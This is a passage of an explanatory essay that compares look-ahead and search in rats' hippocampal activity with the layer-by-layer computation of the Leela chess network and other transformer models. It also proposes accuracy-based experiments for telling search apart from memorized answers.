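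Leela's network probably considers more than one line of play in some positions, but these experiments don't show that it chooses between lines by comparing how they end. The network is a clear example of look-ahead without a delay, but it is doubtful whether it also searches.

### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

Each of Leela's 15 layers can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the network can make at most 15 sequential updates. If it searched like a wavefront, advancing one turn per layer, it could follow many routes at once, as long as it had room to store them, but none beyond 15 turns.

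Some problems have a shortcut that lets a network follow many steps in a few layers. For example, each room in a row might have a sign that names the next room. In one layer, the network can replace every sign with the sign from the room it names, so that each sign now names the room two steps ahead. A second layer extends this to four steps and a third to eight, so ten layers can reach 2^10 = 1,024 steps.

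This is harder when there are choices to make. To find shortest routes by the same doubling method, the network would have to store a distance for every pair of rooms, which is a million numbers for 1,000 rooms. Chess has far too many positions for that. According to Cruz, the seventh move appears to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, because a probe could predict its square only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network. Leela may have too few layers to look further ahead, or its training may have rewarded doing so too little.

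To solve problems of any depth, a network therefore needs extra passes, a shortcut that suits the problem, or stored knowledge of how positions turn out. Extra passes would bring back the delay, but stored knowledge would keep the response fast.

### Deciding before the fork

A rat that runs straight through a fork may have decided somewhere else. In *Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of this in six rats performing the delay-discounting task.

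While a rat rests at a feeder, its hippocampus produces *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts of rapid activity that last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and often replay a path. The researchers measured how often ripples occurred at the feeder, then checked whether the rat showed vicarious trial and error (VTE) at the next fork.

More ripples predicted less VTE, but across more than 11,000 laps this relationship accounted for only about 0.01% of the variation in ripple rates. On laps without VTE, decoded activity at the fork favoured the arm the rat was about to take, while on laps with VTE it was more evenly divided between the arms. Papale and colleagues infer that on the faster laps, those without VTE, the rats had already decided, probably as they left the feeder. However, the rats alternated between sides as usual on 93% of these laps, so they may have followed a routine without making a new decision.

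Papale and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers interrupted ripples with electrical stimulation while rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped maze. These rats showed more VTE than control rats, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The ripples therefore affect hesitation, but there are two plausible explanations for how.

One explanation is that ripples help a rat plan its next trip, so a rat without them has to plan at the fork. Another is that ripples help store what the rat has just learned, so a rat without them remains uncertain and keeps hesitating instead of learning the rule and no longer needing to deliberate. Papale and colleagues think ripples may do both.

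The interruptions continued throughout training and slowed learning, which fits the storage explanation at least as well as the planning one. In the same study, rats showed less VTE as the total number of ripples in a session grew, even after adjustment for the number of laps they had run. This also fits storage at least as well as planning, because stored knowledge would accumulate over a session, whereas a plan for one lap would be of little use ten laps later. In other experiments, interrupting waking ripples did not impair rats' performance, even though they had to memorize new locations in each trial or each day.

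*Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) provides the best evidence for planning. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from four rats in a square arena with 36 wells. The rats alternated between looking for chocolate at an unpredictable well and returning to a home well, which changed each day. While a rat paused away from home, the place cell sequences in its hippocampus often ran from its current position to the home well. These sequences matched the path it was about to take better than the path it had just taken.

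This was also true of the first 19 trips home each day. Each trip combined a starting point and a goal in a new way, so the rats could not have been replaying an earlier trip from start to finish. They also showed no tendency to face the home well during these sequences, so the hippocampus wasn't just representing whatever lay in front of them.

The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. A rat could therefore represent several complete routes during a one-second pause that it was making anyway. But the sequences mostly represented the route the rat went on to take. They might represent a decision the rat had already made, like the goal-directed theta sweeps that occur while rats run.

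To separate planning from storage, experimenters could interrupt ripples in well-trained rats on randomly chosen laps. VTE should increase at the next fork if the ripples support planning, but change little at first if they support storage. Experimenters should also film the rats at the feeder, because a rat that looks around before setting off and then passes the fork without stopping may have hesitated earlier. Researchers who score only the fork would record no deliberation on that lap.

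### Search that ended during training

Practice can remove a delay within a few minutes. In the maze with two forks, Hasz and Redish found more VTE at the first fork on eight of the first ten laps of a session than after lap 50. They found no significant difference between laps 10 and 50. The rats may have worked out which turns were good at the start of each session and then reused the answer, but their hesitation would also have faded if they had only been uncertain at first.

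Researchers know that Leela's network learned from a search because they run the search during training. The full engine plays games against itself and searches before every move. The network then learns to predict how often the search visited each possible move. Suppose a search makes 800 visits, with 600 to one move, 150 to a second and 50 to a third. The network is trained to give those moves probabilities of about 75%, 19% and 6%. With enough training, it can approximate the result of a search without running one.

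Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. *Amortized* here means that the search is done in advance, for training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster-level strength without search. "Without search" means that no outside program tries out lines of play for the network. The network may still look ahead internally, from layer to layer. Jenner and colleagues found such look-ahead in Leela, which they also tested without outside search.

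Such a network also can't rely on a list of memorized positions, because chess games soon reach positions that no one has played before. It has to generalize, and the forgotten puzzles show how this can go wrong. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move. Training would therefore have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up. Instead, the network seems to have applied a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it doesn't.

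Like the cheese test, the puzzles present a situation in which a response that was usually good is now wrong, and working out the consequences would reveal the mistake. A fast system that has only stored the results of past searches should fail such tests more often than one that searches afresh.

### What to measure instead of time

When latency is flat, experimenters can measure accuracy instead. They can increase depth and branching factor separately and record where errors begin to appear. A serial searcher with a fixed deadline should become less accurate as either depth or branching factor grows. A fixed-depth parallel searcher should be much more sensitive to depth than to branching factor. If a system retrieves memorized answers, its accuracy should depend mainly on how familiar the problems are.

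This method also suits language models that have to answer without written reasoning. Vankov and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning barely affected gpt-oss-120b on five of six tasks, but they could not tell whether the model computed those answers in a few passes or remembered similar problems. Newly invented problems would help distinguish the two. For example, an experimenter could list who reports to whom among 50 made-up people, then ask who is two, four or eight levels above one of them. If accuracy were 95% at two levels and 20% at eight, but rose to 95% at eight when the model could write out its steps, this would show that the model can interpret the question but can't complete a chain of eight links in the passes available.

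The experimenter should name the starting person last, so that the model can't begin following that person's chain while it reads the list. The answer should also be a single token, because each extra token gives the model another forward pass. Even with these precautions, the test would measure only how many dependent steps the model can perform. A test for search would need a problem with competing routes that lead to different outcomes.

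Decoding a network layer by layer can reveal a delay that a clock can't measure. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of Leela's network that stopped after different numbers of layers:

| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| 15 | 2,268 |

The last few layers contributed most of the network's playing strength, and they helped most on hard puzzles. An experimenter could therefore use the first layer that ranks the correct move highest as a kind of response time. This measure can mislead, because an early layer may rank the winning move highest simply because it is a capture, and a later layer may rank another move above it.

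The network's top-ranked move can also change several times in one pass. In one puzzle, it ranked queen moves highest at first, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. The network gives every legal move a probability at every layer, so these changes show that its ranking shifts as it computes. They don't show that it considers the moves one at a time, as a player might.

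Interventions are the best replacement for latency as evidence because they test what the choice depends on. The experiments on Leela intervened on representations of future moves, which is enough to establish look-ahead. To establish search, researchers would need to find the network's estimate of how each line ends and change one estimate without changing the line. If the network then switched to a different first move, it would be choosing by predicted outcome, even though its response time had not changed.
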